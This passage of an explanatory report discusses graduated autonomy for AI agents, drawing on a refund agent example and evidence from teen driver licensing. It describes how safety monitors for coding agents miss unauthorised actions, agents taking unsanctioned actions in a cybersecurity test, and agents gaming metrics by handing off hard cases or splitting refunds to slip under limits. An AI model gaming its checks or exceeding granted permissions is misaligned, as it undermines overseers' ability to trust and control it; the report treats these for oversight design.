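With a trust score of at most 1 and a threshold of 1.2, an agent can never act alone on anything with a risk above 0.83, so the formula produces a ceiling. Larsen and Moghaddam set their ceiling directly. Legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a set amount always need a person, however much trust the agent has earned elsewhere. A ceiling makes sense where a single error would cost more than the shop could save by removing the check, or where the action is so rare that a useful track record would take years to build.

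*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil chooses such limits. It notes that Feng and colleagues offer no procedure for choosing a level. In ExxonMobil's procedure, reviewers first assess what a system can do, which sets the highest level worth considering. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable and choose a lower one if it isn't. If even the lowest level is too risky, the company should redesign the system before using it.

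ExxonMobil has held two systems one level of autonomy below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do so unsupervised, but a person approves its consequential actions because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt dependent data. The other reads reports from oil and gas wells and only advises engineers, because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues expect to raise some of these limits as the company gets better at checking and reversing the systems' work. They have not yet evaluated the framework across the company's other applications.

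An expiry date ends a permission unless the grantor renews it, which protects the shop if its checks stop. Without an expiry date, if the reviewer leaves and nobody takes over, nobody will be there to find two wrong refunds in a weekly sample, and the agent will keep its $500 limit indefinitely. When a permission expires, the payment system sends the agent back to drafting. The clerks then have to approve every refund, and the head of customer service will soon hear about it. She will be tempted to renew the permission without checking the agent's work, so the shop should require her to record the recent error rate when she renews it.

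The period should be long enough to collect useful evidence. Three months would give the shop about 390 rechecked larger refunds. For dangerous actions, the period could be as short as a single task, as Tomašev and colleagues propose.

### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that every agent's autonomy should be limited. They grade agents by how much the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use, then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, which they call full autonomy, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance.

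Mitchell and colleagues examine values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control. Below the highest level of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can use and can block dangerous connections. A fully autonomous agent could write code that nobody foresaw, including code that overrides human control. They accept that some benefits, such as efficiency, can also grow with autonomy, but find no clear benefit in full autonomy.

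Their evidence is a review of products and earlier research, so it cannot show how often agents at each level cause harm. Feng and colleagues see possible exceptions for their own highest level, such as an agent confined to a simulation, or work so complex that human corrections make it worse. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) agree with Mitchell and colleagues but define "fully autonomous" AI as AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They don't oppose autonomy with such oversight. A refund agent that pays up to $500 by itself is not fully autonomous by either definition.

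Narrow permissions with upper limits partly answer this objection, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves prefer partly autonomous systems with clear boundaries. If the payment system accepts only refunds of up to $500 to the original card, an agent that can't alter that system can't raise the limit by writing new code.

But Mitchell and colleagues also warn that actions which seem safe individually can be harmful in combination. An agent allowed to change a customer's email address and send password resets could use both to give a stranger access to the account, even though the shop might rate each action as low risk. The shop could forbid resets for two days after an email change, but only if someone has thought of that combination.

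Ceilings on particular actions also do little if the agent has a tool that can do almost anything. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes this as a case of access wider than intended authority. If the shop gives its agent unrestricted internet access to track parcels, the agent can also write to strangers. To allow the tracking without the writing, the shop has to narrow the tool itself, for example by letting the agent reach only the delivery companies' tracking pages.

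## What graduated licensing did for new drivers

Driving already uses permissions that start narrow and widen over time. Under *graduated driver licensing*, new drivers practise with a supervisor, then drive alone with restrictions, and then drive without them. New Zealand introduced the first full scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*, and most US states have followed. Northern Ireland launched the UK's first in October 2026, as Jervis reports in *Extra restrictions on young drivers as UK’s first graduated licence scheme launches*. Researchers have measured what happened to crashes in many of these places, so there is far more evidence about staged licences than about staged permissions for AI agents.

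### The three stages

*Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) describes the rules in two states. In North Carolina, a 15-year-old who has taken a driver education course can get a learner permit, then must drive with an adult for at least 12 months. At the intermediate stage, the teenager may drive unsupervised, but not between 9 pm and 5 am or with more than one passenger under 21. Those limits end after six months or on the driver's eighteenth birthday. California requires six months with a permit, including 50 hours of supervised driving. It then bans driving between 11 pm and 5 am and carrying passengers under 20, for 12 months or until the driver turns 18.

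Both schemes start with practice where a mistake does the least harm. A supervisor can tell a learner to brake, and a teenager driving alone on a quiet afternoon has no friends in the car who could distract them or get hurt. Newstead, Oxley and colleagues (2025) note in *Review of Queensland's Learner Driver Program* that the risk is particularly high in the first six to twelve months of driving alone and takes several years to level off. The worst of that period should be over by the time the law lets someone drive a carload of friends at midnight. The shop's refund agent goes through similar stages, from drafts to small refunds to larger ones.

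### What the evaluations found

Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) reviewed 34 studies in the Cochrane systematic review *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*. The schemes differed too much to pool the results, but crash rates fell in every jurisdiction. Among 16-year-olds, the median fall in the first year was 15.5% for all crashes and 21% for crashes with injuries. Each figure comes from only five studies, and the falls in injury crashes ranged from 2% to 46%. The rates are per head of population, so the falls include crashes that teenagers avoided because they could not yet drive alone.

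*Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt and colleagues, 2010) compared US states from 1996 to 2007, using the fatal crash rate of drivers aged 30 to 59 to allow for other influences. Among 15- to 17-year-olds, the fatal crash rate was 30% lower under laws rated good than under laws rated poor. Fatal crashes fell further where states had stricter limits on night driving, allowed at most one teenage passenger, or made teenagers wait longer for a permit or licence. Requiring more hours of practice made no difference, and a longer compulsory learner period made none beyond the delay it caused.

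That casts some doubt on the idea that supervised practice makes better drivers, though other evidence is more favorable. The New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Final Regulatory Impact Statement* cites the Australian state of Victoria, which in 2007 extended its learner period from six to 12 months and required 120 hours of supervised driving. Among drivers aged 18 to 23 in their first year of driving unsupervised, crashes causing death or serious injury fell by 19%. However, Victoria changed several rules at once, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from practice.

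The clearest result for a single limit comes from New South Wales, which banned first-year drivers from carrying several young passengers late at night. Such trips had accounted for a fifth of these drivers' traffic deaths. Moore and Morris (2024), in *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers*, found that the ban more than halved such crashes and found no sign that it slowed the growth of driving skill. Crashes earlier in the evening also fell. Purdue University's summary of the study reports fewer night-time crashes with several passengers in the second and third years of driving, when the ban no longer applied. According to NBER's *An Australian Lesson in Preventing Teenagers’ Driving Mishaps*, this narrow rule did about as much good as broader policies that delay driving altogether. This result supports setting limits by kind of action, as the shop does with large refunds.

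None of the systematic reviews of these laws in *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* used randomised trials. A state normally changes the law for everyone at once, so researchers have to compare it with its own past or with other states. Fuel prices or a recession can also affect teenagers' driving over the same period. The fall in crashes among 16-year-olds has appeared in so many places that such factors are unlikely to explain all of it. The results for older teenagers are much less consistent.

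### The rise at age 18

*Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) analysed fatal crashes in every US state from 1986 to 2007. It compared periods when states restricted both night driving and passengers to periods when they had no graduated licensing scheme.

| Driver's age | Fatal crash rate compared with no scheme | 95% confidence interval |
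|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26% lower | 35% to 16% lower |
| 17 | 9% lower | 17% lower to 1% higher |
| 18 | 12% higher | 1% to 23% higher |
| 19 | 5% higher | 2% lower to 13% higher |
| 16 to 19 together | 3% lower | 8% lower to 3% higher |

According to the medical news site MDedge, the researchers estimated that, under strong and weak schemes combined, 16-year-old drivers had 1,348 fewer fatal crashes since 1996 and 18-year-olds had 1,086 more. On those figures, the increase at 18 offset about four-fifths of the reduction at 16.

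One explanation is that teenagers who have never driven at night or with friends may do both for the first time at 18, when the limits end, and make the mistakes they would otherwise have made at 16. Another is that some teenagers wait until they are 18 to start. Most US schemes cover only new drivers under 18, so those who wait can skip the supervised year and the restrictions. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* (Tefft, Williams and Grabowski, 2014) describes this second possibility and notes that there was little reliable data on when young people got their licences.

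Foss and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2011 study, tested both ideas on about 1.65 million new drivers in California and North Carolina. They measured how long each person drove alone before a first crash. If the limits only postponed learning, people who started at 16 under the scheme should have lost their advantage once the limits ended. In North Carolina, they crashed about 10% less than people who had started at 16 before the scheme, and the gap was still there three years later, at 19. With a different adjustment, which uses beginners aged 25 to 54 to allow for general trends, they crashed 10% more by the end of the third year. Foss and colleagues distrust that result because older beginners improve faster and because migration had changed the makeup of the older group. On balance, the evidence is against delayed learning, but it doesn't rule it out.

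Some evidence also weighs against the waiting explanation. People who started at 18 crashed no more often after the schemes began than before. Foss and colleagues note that teenagers rarely give the rules as a reason for waiting, and most of the later studies they cite found neither more crashes at 18 nor many more people getting licences at that age. But if more teenagers had waited, crashes among 18-year-olds could have risen even if each new driver was as safe as before, and a study that follows only licensed drivers can't detect such a rise.

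Newer evidence from Ohio suggests that new drivers who skip the scheme crash more. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed people under 25 who first took the state's road test in 2018. Only applicants under 18 had to complete classes, professional lessons and 50 hours of practice. In their first year with a licence, drivers licensed at 16 had 130 crashes per 1,000 drivers, against 180 for those licensed at 18. The gap narrowed but remained after Walshe and colleagues adjusted for neighbourhood income and education, time with a permit and test results. People licensed at 18 may still differ in ways the records don't show, so the exemption may not be why they crash more.

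Virginia is narrowing its own exemption. From 1 January 2027, first-time drivers aged 18 to 20 must both take a driver education course and hold a learner permit for at least 90 days (All Virginia News, *First-time Virginia drivers ages 18 to 20 will need driver's ed*, 2026). Until then, they can choose one or the other. Supporters argued that inexperience causes early crashes at any age (Cline, *Virginia to require driver’s education for first-time drivers ages 18 to 20*, 2026).

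The two explanations suggest different precautions when an agent is restricted for a long time. If delayed learning is the problem, a year of paying only small refunds would leave the shop unprepared for large ones, with no record of the agent's judgment on them and a reviewer who has no practice at spotting the mistakes. The shop could avoid this by having the agent draft large refunds for a clerk during that year. If waiting is the problem, the danger comes from agents that never went through the restrictions. A sales team that finds the rules tiresome might connect its own agent to the payment system with an employee's password, or the restrictions might lapse on a fixed date whether or not anyone had checked the agent's work. The shop would need to apply its limits to every new agent, however it arrived, and lift them only after looking at results.

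### Promotion by time served

Graduated schemes usually test driving skill once, before a driver first goes out alone. Moving from the intermediate stage to a full licence mostly depends on time. In the California and North Carolina schemes that Foss and colleagues describe, the limits expire. British Columbia and New Zealand were unusual in requiring a second road test, and both have decided to drop it.

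On 19 October 2026, British Columbia replaced its second test with a check of the driver's record. *Changes to the Graduated Licensing Program*, from the province's public motor insurer, ICBC, lists the criteria. A driver under 25 needs 24 months of safe driving, or 18 with an approved course, and a driver of 25 or over needs 12. During that time, the driver must have no suspensions and no convictions for excessive speed or using an electronic device. The new licence still carries restrictions for another 12 months, including a ban on any alcohol (Government of British Columbia, 2026).

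New Zealand will make a similar change on 25 January 2027. The New Zealand Ministry of Transport says drivers under 25 will spend 12 months on a restricted licence and older drivers will spend six, with six months added for any demerit points for traffic offences. About 20% of restricted drivers had demerit points when the Ministry assessed the plan, so most would move up on schedule. The Ministry cited an evaluation in New South Wales in which two years without an offence predicted crash reductions better than a final test did, although the two together predicted them best. It also wanted to remove an obstacle for new drivers, three in ten of whom were getting stuck on a lower licence or moving up slowly, partly because of cost and test anxiety. The Australasian College of Road Safety supports that aim but objects that a fairly short restricted period, extended for demerit points, falls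 behind international best practice.

Measured skill predicts crashes to some extent. In Ohio, each extra failed road test before licensing was associated with 11% more crashes in the first two months, after adjustment for other factors. The New Zealand Ministry cites a Queensland study in which drivers who failed a hazard-spotting test were 25% more likely to crash in the following year. It is less certain whether teaching such skills prevents crashes. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a randomised trial of 999 learner drivers in Pennsylvania that should help to answer this.

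The fall in crashes is therefore much better evidence for restricting what beginners do than for promoting them on measured performance, which these schemes seldom do after the first road test. Foss and colleagues think the large effects in many earlier studies came mostly from teenagers driving less. They also cite an estimate that better driving explained about half of the fall in fatal crashes among 16-year-olds, so restriction may not explain the whole effect. For the shop, this is a good reason to start its agent on small refunds, but it offers little help in deciding whether 300 correct small refunds justify a higher limit.

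### How far the comparison holds

Teenage drivers get safer partly by growing up, which agents can't do. Even under North Carolina's scheme, people who started driving at 16 were about twice as likely to crash in their first months as people who started between 25 and 54, although Foss and colleagues caution that late starters differ in more than age. Drivers also learn from practice, but an agent with a fixed model and no memory between cases is exactly as good after six months of small refunds as on the first day. For such an agent, the restricted period is only a test, so the shop should measure it in checked refunds rather than months. Agents that keep memories or receive updates based on corrections may improve, but their old records are then weaker evidence of how well they work now.

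Copies of an agent can share every fault, whereas drivers differ from one another. If a state gives full licences to 1,000 new drivers and 5% of them have a dangerous habit, it adds 50 dangerous drivers to the roads. If 1,000 shops promote the same agent, and there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden flaw that makes it accept forged receipts, there is a 95% chance that none of the shops has the problem and a 5% chance that all of them do. The shops' clean records are less reassuring than those of 1,000 separate drivers, because fraudsters may not have found the flaw yet. A supplier can limit the damage by promoting the agent in a few shops first and waiting before promoting it in the others.

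In one respect, agents are much easier to judge than new drivers. A licensing authority sees little of a driver's conduct beyond crashes and offences that come to police attention, which are rare. At the average crash rate in the Ohio study, a new driver has about an 87% chance of a first year without a reported crash. A driver with twice that crash rate still has about a 75% chance, so a clean year does little to distinguish the two. The shop can log every refund and recheck as many as its reviewer has time for. In 1,000 rechecked refunds, which take the reviewer ten weeks, an agent with a 1% error rate will have made about 10 mistakes, and one with a 2% error rate about 20.

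Logs can also help set the limits. New South Wales could aim its ban at late-night trips with several friends because past crashes had shown how dangerous they were. A shop with a new agent has no such history, so it has to guess which refunds are risky, such as large ones. After checking refunds for a few months, it may find that most mistakes involve old orders or partial returns, and it can then send those to a clerk regardless of the amount.

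## Measuring whether the agent complies

The shop's payment log records that the agent refunded $38 on Tuesday, but not whether the shop owed the money, so a person or an automated system has to judge that. The table lists seven measures the shop could use.

| Measure | What the shop would count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | Drafts that a clerk changes or rejects | Wrong drafts that clerks approve, and everything the agent does once it stops drafting |
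| Overrides | Refunds that someone stops or reverses | Errors that nobody was watching for |
| Rule violations | Attempts to pay above the limit or to another card | Breaches that simple software can't recognise, such as an improper promise in an email |
| Incidents | Losses serious enough to report | Small errors, however many, and near misses |
| Complaints | Customers who say the shop treated them wrongly | Overpayments, since few customers object to them |
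| Outcome audits | Refunds that turn out, weeks later, not to have been owed | Recent faults, and improper steps that happened to end well |
| Scores from another model | Refunds that a second AI model rates as wrong | Errors that both models make |

Some of these measures catch errors that others miss. Complaints reveal customers who received too little, while outcome audits reveal those who received too much. Counting corrections takes no extra work while clerks are still approving drafts, so corrections are the obvious basis for a first promotion, but their reliability depends entirely on how carefully the clerks read.

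### Following rules and doing good work

*Compliance* means following the rules, and *quality* means doing the job well. The refund agent might pay the right amount but tell the customer about somebody else's order. Or it might follow every rule but take a week to answer.

In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents jobs for a day in simulated organisations, with other AI models playing their coworkers. The agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could meet alone with the materials provided, but only 69.7% of those that depended on other people, such as on whose approval the agent needed. In one run, an agent rebuilt a television schedule correctly but offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. When the strongest agents failed a task with both kinds of check, they had done all the technical work correctly 79% of the time, so a manager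 who looked only at the finished work would have passed those runs.

Better work is also weak evidence of better compliance. When Barres and colleagues let models reason for longer, failures to take required actions fell by 30%, but failures to avoid forbidden ones fell by only 10%. They kept only tasks that at least one model had failed, so their failure rates are probably too high for ordinary office work. The gap is still a good reason for the shop to record the two kinds of failure separately. It might accept slight errors in 2% of refunds but no disclosures of customer data.

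### Who does the measuring

The head of customer service, the developer or an auditor the developer pays may gain from a good result when they measure the agent. The shop can reduce this problem if its payment system selects the sample at random and the reviewer reports to the finance department, which has to explain the losses.

Somebody with an interest in the result still chooses an automatic monitor's instructions, even though the monitor gains nothing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that allows or blocks actions by the company's coding agent. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but mistaken something in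 the session for the user's consent. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the monitor so that the agent can't talk it into approving an action.

A monitor also needs the actual rules. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether agents had handled their workdays well, without showing them the specific checks. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that had failed. The models often described the forbidden act and called it right. They approved the agent's work in all 30 readings of the runs with the unauthorised advertising offer. If the shop asks a second model whether a refund "looks fine", that model will probably miss violations too. The shop would do better to ask about each rule in the policy, such as whether the parcel arrived within 30 days and whether the card matches the order.

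### Two reviewers as the baseline

Suppose the reviewer disagrees with 7 of the agent's 100 sampled refunds, and a second reviewer, working separately, disagrees with the first on 6 of the same 100. Many of the agent's apparent errors may then be matters of judgment, and 7% may overstate its error rate. For example, careful people will disagree about whether an item meets a return policy's requirement of "reasonable condition."

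In *CoworkerBench*, human reviewers agreed with an AI judge on 93.1% of checks and with each other on 90.4%. Because the humans also disagreed with each other, a disagreement with the AI judge doesn't necessarily mean the judge was wrong. Human agreement can be much lower. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training judged whether 40 data analyses contained major errors. Their agreement averaged 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. An AI reviewer matched the majority on 28 of the 40, but it is hard to say whether that is a good result because the majority was often two against one.

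Simple percentages mislead when errors are rare. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer objects. For the reviewer who approves everything, both are 0.98, so kappa is zero.

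The baseline applies only to matters of judgment. Whether a parcel arrived within 30 days is a matter of fact, so an agent that gets it wrong is still wrong even if two reviewers make the same mistake. Reviewers can also settle many differences by discussion. After discussing 150 runs, the reviewers for Barres and colleagues agreed on every check. The AI judge disagreed with them on eight of those runs, each time passing a run that they had failed. The shop should therefore look at which way the judge disagrees with reviewers, as well as how often.

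### How many errors a sample finds

If 2% of the agent's 1,000 weekly refunds are wrong, there are 20 errors. A reviewer who checks 10% of refunds will come across about two of them. If the reviewer misses 40% of the errors in front of them, the expected number falls to 1.2:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.40) = 1.2

The reviewer will report no errors in nearly three weeks out of ten. A perfect reviewer would trigger the shop's two-error rule for demotion in about 61% of weeks, but this one would trigger it in only about 34%.

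Reviewers also object to refunds that were correct. If this happens with 1% of correct refunds, it adds about one false alarm a week, for a total of 2.2 objections. The shop would then see roughly the right number of errors, although nearly half of them would be false and the reviewer would have missed 40% of the real ones. If *m* is the miss rate, *f* is the false alarm rate and *r* is the share of sampled refunds the reviewer objects to, the real error rate *e* is:

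*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

When *r* is 2.18%, this gives 0.0118 / 0.59, or 2%. The weekly reports include *r* but not *m* or *f*. A second person can find most false alarms by rechecking the few refunds the reviewer objected to. Misses are harder to find because they look exactly like correct refunds in the report.

Doubling the sample to 200 refunds would raise the expected number of noticed errors from 1.2 to 2.4 but take another ten hours a week. Halving the miss rate to 20% would raise it from 1.2 to 1.6 without a larger sample. The shop could also check a higher share of the larger refunds, for example 60 of the 300 larger ones and 40 of the 700 small ones. Each error in the sampled larger refunds would then represent five among all the week's larger refunds, and each error in the sampled small refunds would represent 17.5 among all the small ones.

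### Why corrections may fall

A falling correction rate can mean the agent has improved or the reviewer has become less careful. Suppose the agent's error rate stays at 2% while the reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 40%. Corrections fall from 1.8 to 1.2 per 100 refunds, so the agent appears to have improved by a third. *The Digital Apprentice*, which makes a low correction rate a condition of promotion, acknowledges this weakness and proposes monitoring the reviewers too.

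*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on people who supervise machines. It found that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. The paper also examines automation bias, in which people miss problems that an imperfect decision aid doesn't flag, or follow its bad advice. Training and instructions don't prevent this bias, so telling clerks to read more carefully is unlikely to be enough.

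As an agent improves, its reviewer can start to miss a larger share of its mistakes because they are rarer. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching for a target missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half the trials and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite similar rises across many tasks, and studies in which radiologists and airport security officers were affected much as novices were. These are visual searches, so the size of the effect may differ for someone comparing a refund with a policy. But the shop shouldn't assume that a miss rate measured when the agent made many mistakes still holds when it makes few.

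Reviewers miss more after long runs of approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of the testers refused. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was comparing its own product with human review, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk, so careful professionals might do better. If the shop's clerks did no better, though, they would catch about 3 of the 20 wrong refunds among 1,000 drafts, and the resulting correction rate of 0.3% would make the agent look ready for promotion.

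Reviewers also need to see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make the command's effects clear. A clerk should therefore see the amount, the return date and the relevant rule, instead of a line of code.

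Clearer displays have limits, however. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tried it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier session, a participant believed an agent's log that listed three items added to a shopping basket, but the basket held only two. The shop's reviewer should open the order record rather than rely on the agent's summary.

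Sending more actions to a tired reviewer may reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who was perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then steadily less so. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when software sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64% of actions. The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers. Still, it suggests that the shop should limit how many refunds one person checks in a sitting.

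### Seeded errors

The shop can estimate its reviewer's miss rate with *seeded errors*, which are deliberately wrong cases mixed into normal work. Suppose it adds five to the reviewer's sample each week, and after ten weeks the reviewer has caught 30 of the 50. The measured miss rate is 40%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. If the reviewer has found real errors in 1.2% of refunds, the actual error rate is probably between 1.7% and 2.6%. The shop must keep the seeded cases out of the payment system, so that approving one doesn't pay out money, and out of the agent's track record.

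Airports have done this for years by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. At many airports, screeners who score below a minimum on these images must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the images. But screeners judged that 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons. The shop could make its seeded errors more realistic by copying past mistakes and changing the names and dates.

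Seeded errors also need to be as subtle as real ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors, including 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If a shop planted only obvious errors, such as $5,000 refunds for $50 shoes, it would learn little about whether its reviewer could notice a return that was two days late.

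Planting errors can change how people search as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a rare letter T among Ls. Extra trials with known targets helped them find more of the other Ts, but the benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) simulated breast screening and found that planted targets raised both correct detections and false alarms, with no convincing gain over having two people read each image. A few more false alarms may be acceptable for the shop, since a second look at a refund takes six minutes.

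The same method works on automatic monitors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model looked for planted errors in financial briefs drafted by AI. It caught none when it couldn't look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all with nine. If the shop tests its monitor with full access to order records and then restricts that access to save money, it will have to measure the miss rate again.

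### Informed trust or habit

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before acting, but users could turn on full automatic approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with about 5% for new users.

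Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving every step to watching for trouble. The rise in interruptions supports that view, since people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt, but it has other explanations. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so automatic approval would itself cause some of the increase. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks and that the default settings pushed new users towards manual approval. Also, only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

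Later figures suggest habit more than trust, at least for single actions. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Most of the paid testers approved even a clearly dangerous command, which is hard to explain as informed trust. The high approval rate is weaker evidence, because nearly all the commands may have been safe. Users evidently read some things with care, since they rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them.

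Automatic approval may still be reasonable for someone who knows they have stopped reading the requests. But none of these figures compares users' trust with the agent's error rate on their own work. Software is also easier to supervise than refunds because, as Anthropic notes, people can test code before releasing it, while a refund reaches the customer straight away.

### Raising the score without better conduct

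Tomašev and colleagues recognised that an agent can raise its score by avoiding hard tasks. Suppose 100 of the week's 1,000 refunds are hard, and the refund agent gets 15 of them wrong, along with 5 of the 900 easy ones. Its error rate is 2%. If it passes all 100 hard cases to clerks, its error rate falls to 0.6%, although it handles no refund better than before and the clerks have 100 more cases to read.

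Handing a hard case to a clerk is often the right thing to do, so the shop shouldn't penalize the agent for it. Before the clerk decides, the shop can have the agent record what it would have done, and count those answers separately. The shop should also report the share of cases handed over alongside the error rate. If the error rate falls while that share rises from 2% to 10%, the agent may just be choosing easier cases.

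An agent could also split a $90 refund into two of $45 to stay below a $50 limit. If the shop checks each payment separately, it sees two correct small refunds. Adding up the refunds for each order would expose the split, and limiting that total would stop it.

The operator has even more ways to improve the agent's record without changing its behavior. A manager could give the reviewer two minutes per refund instead of six, relabel errors as goodwill payments, or make the complaints form harder to find. The shop can make this harder by writing down what counts as an error before it sees the results, and by having the finance department approve any change to that definition, the sample or the time allowed for each check.

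## How much evidence justifies more autonomy

If the shop's reviewer checks 100 of the agent's refunds and finds nothing wrong, the agent may still make mistakes. An agent that gets one refund in 50 wrong has a 13% chance of getting 100 in a row right. Before giving the agent more autonomy, the grantor needs to know how high its error rate could plausibly be and whether that rate would be acceptable.

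### The rule of three

Suppose the agent gets each refund wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* correct refunds in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As *p* rises, such a run becomes less likely, and statisticians usually stop taking a rate seriously once the chance falls below 5%. The highest plausible error rate therefore satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

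*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean actions is about 3/*n*. The bound is 3% after 100 clean refunds, 1.2% after 250 and 0.01% after 30,000. At 100 checks a week, the shop's reviewer would need almost six years to check 30,000 refunds.

The rule assumes the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer misses 40% of them, the reviewer notices errors at a rate of only 0.6*p*. After 250 refunds with no noticed errors, the shop can conclude that 0.6*p* is below 1.2%, so *p* is below 2%. To lower the bound on *p* to 1.2%, it would need about 417 refunds with no noticed errors.

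False alarms can make an agent look less reliable than it is. A reviewer who objects to 1% of correct refunds has a 92% chance of objecting at least once in 250 refunds, even if all of them are correct, so a second person should settle each objection before it counts. A real error raises the bound, but the record still counts as evidence. The bound is about 4.7/*n* with one error and 6.3/*n* with two, so an agent with one error in 250 refunds has a bound of 1.9%.

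How low the bound needs to be depends on what an error costs. A clerk who spends six minutes checking a draft costs the shop $3. If the agent acts alone, the shop saves that $3 but pays for any errors the clerk would have caught. The table shows the error rate at which the savings equal the cost of those errors, and how many clean actions would put the bound at that rate. It assumes that clerks catch every error, and the costs are invented.

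| Action | Cost of one error | Break-even error rate | Clean actions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | $20 | 15% | 20 |
| Larger refund | $120 | 2.5% | 120 |
| Refund of $2,000 | $2,000 | 0.15% | 2,000 |
| Email that could expose all customer records | $3 million | 0.0001% | 3 million |

The shop would probably want fewer than 15% of its small refunds to be wrong, since mistakes also annoy customers and attract fraudsters. Even with a stricter limit, it can collect enough evidence about small refunds in an afternoon. For $2,000 refunds, if it pays five a week, it would need nearly eight years without an error.

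### Deciding as the evidence arrives

Running a fixed number of checks can be wasteful, because the first half may already provide enough evidence to decide. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes methods for retesting AI agents, recommends a *sequential test* because every trial of an agent costs money. In a sequential test, the tester reviews the evidence after each result and stops as soon as it is strong enough.

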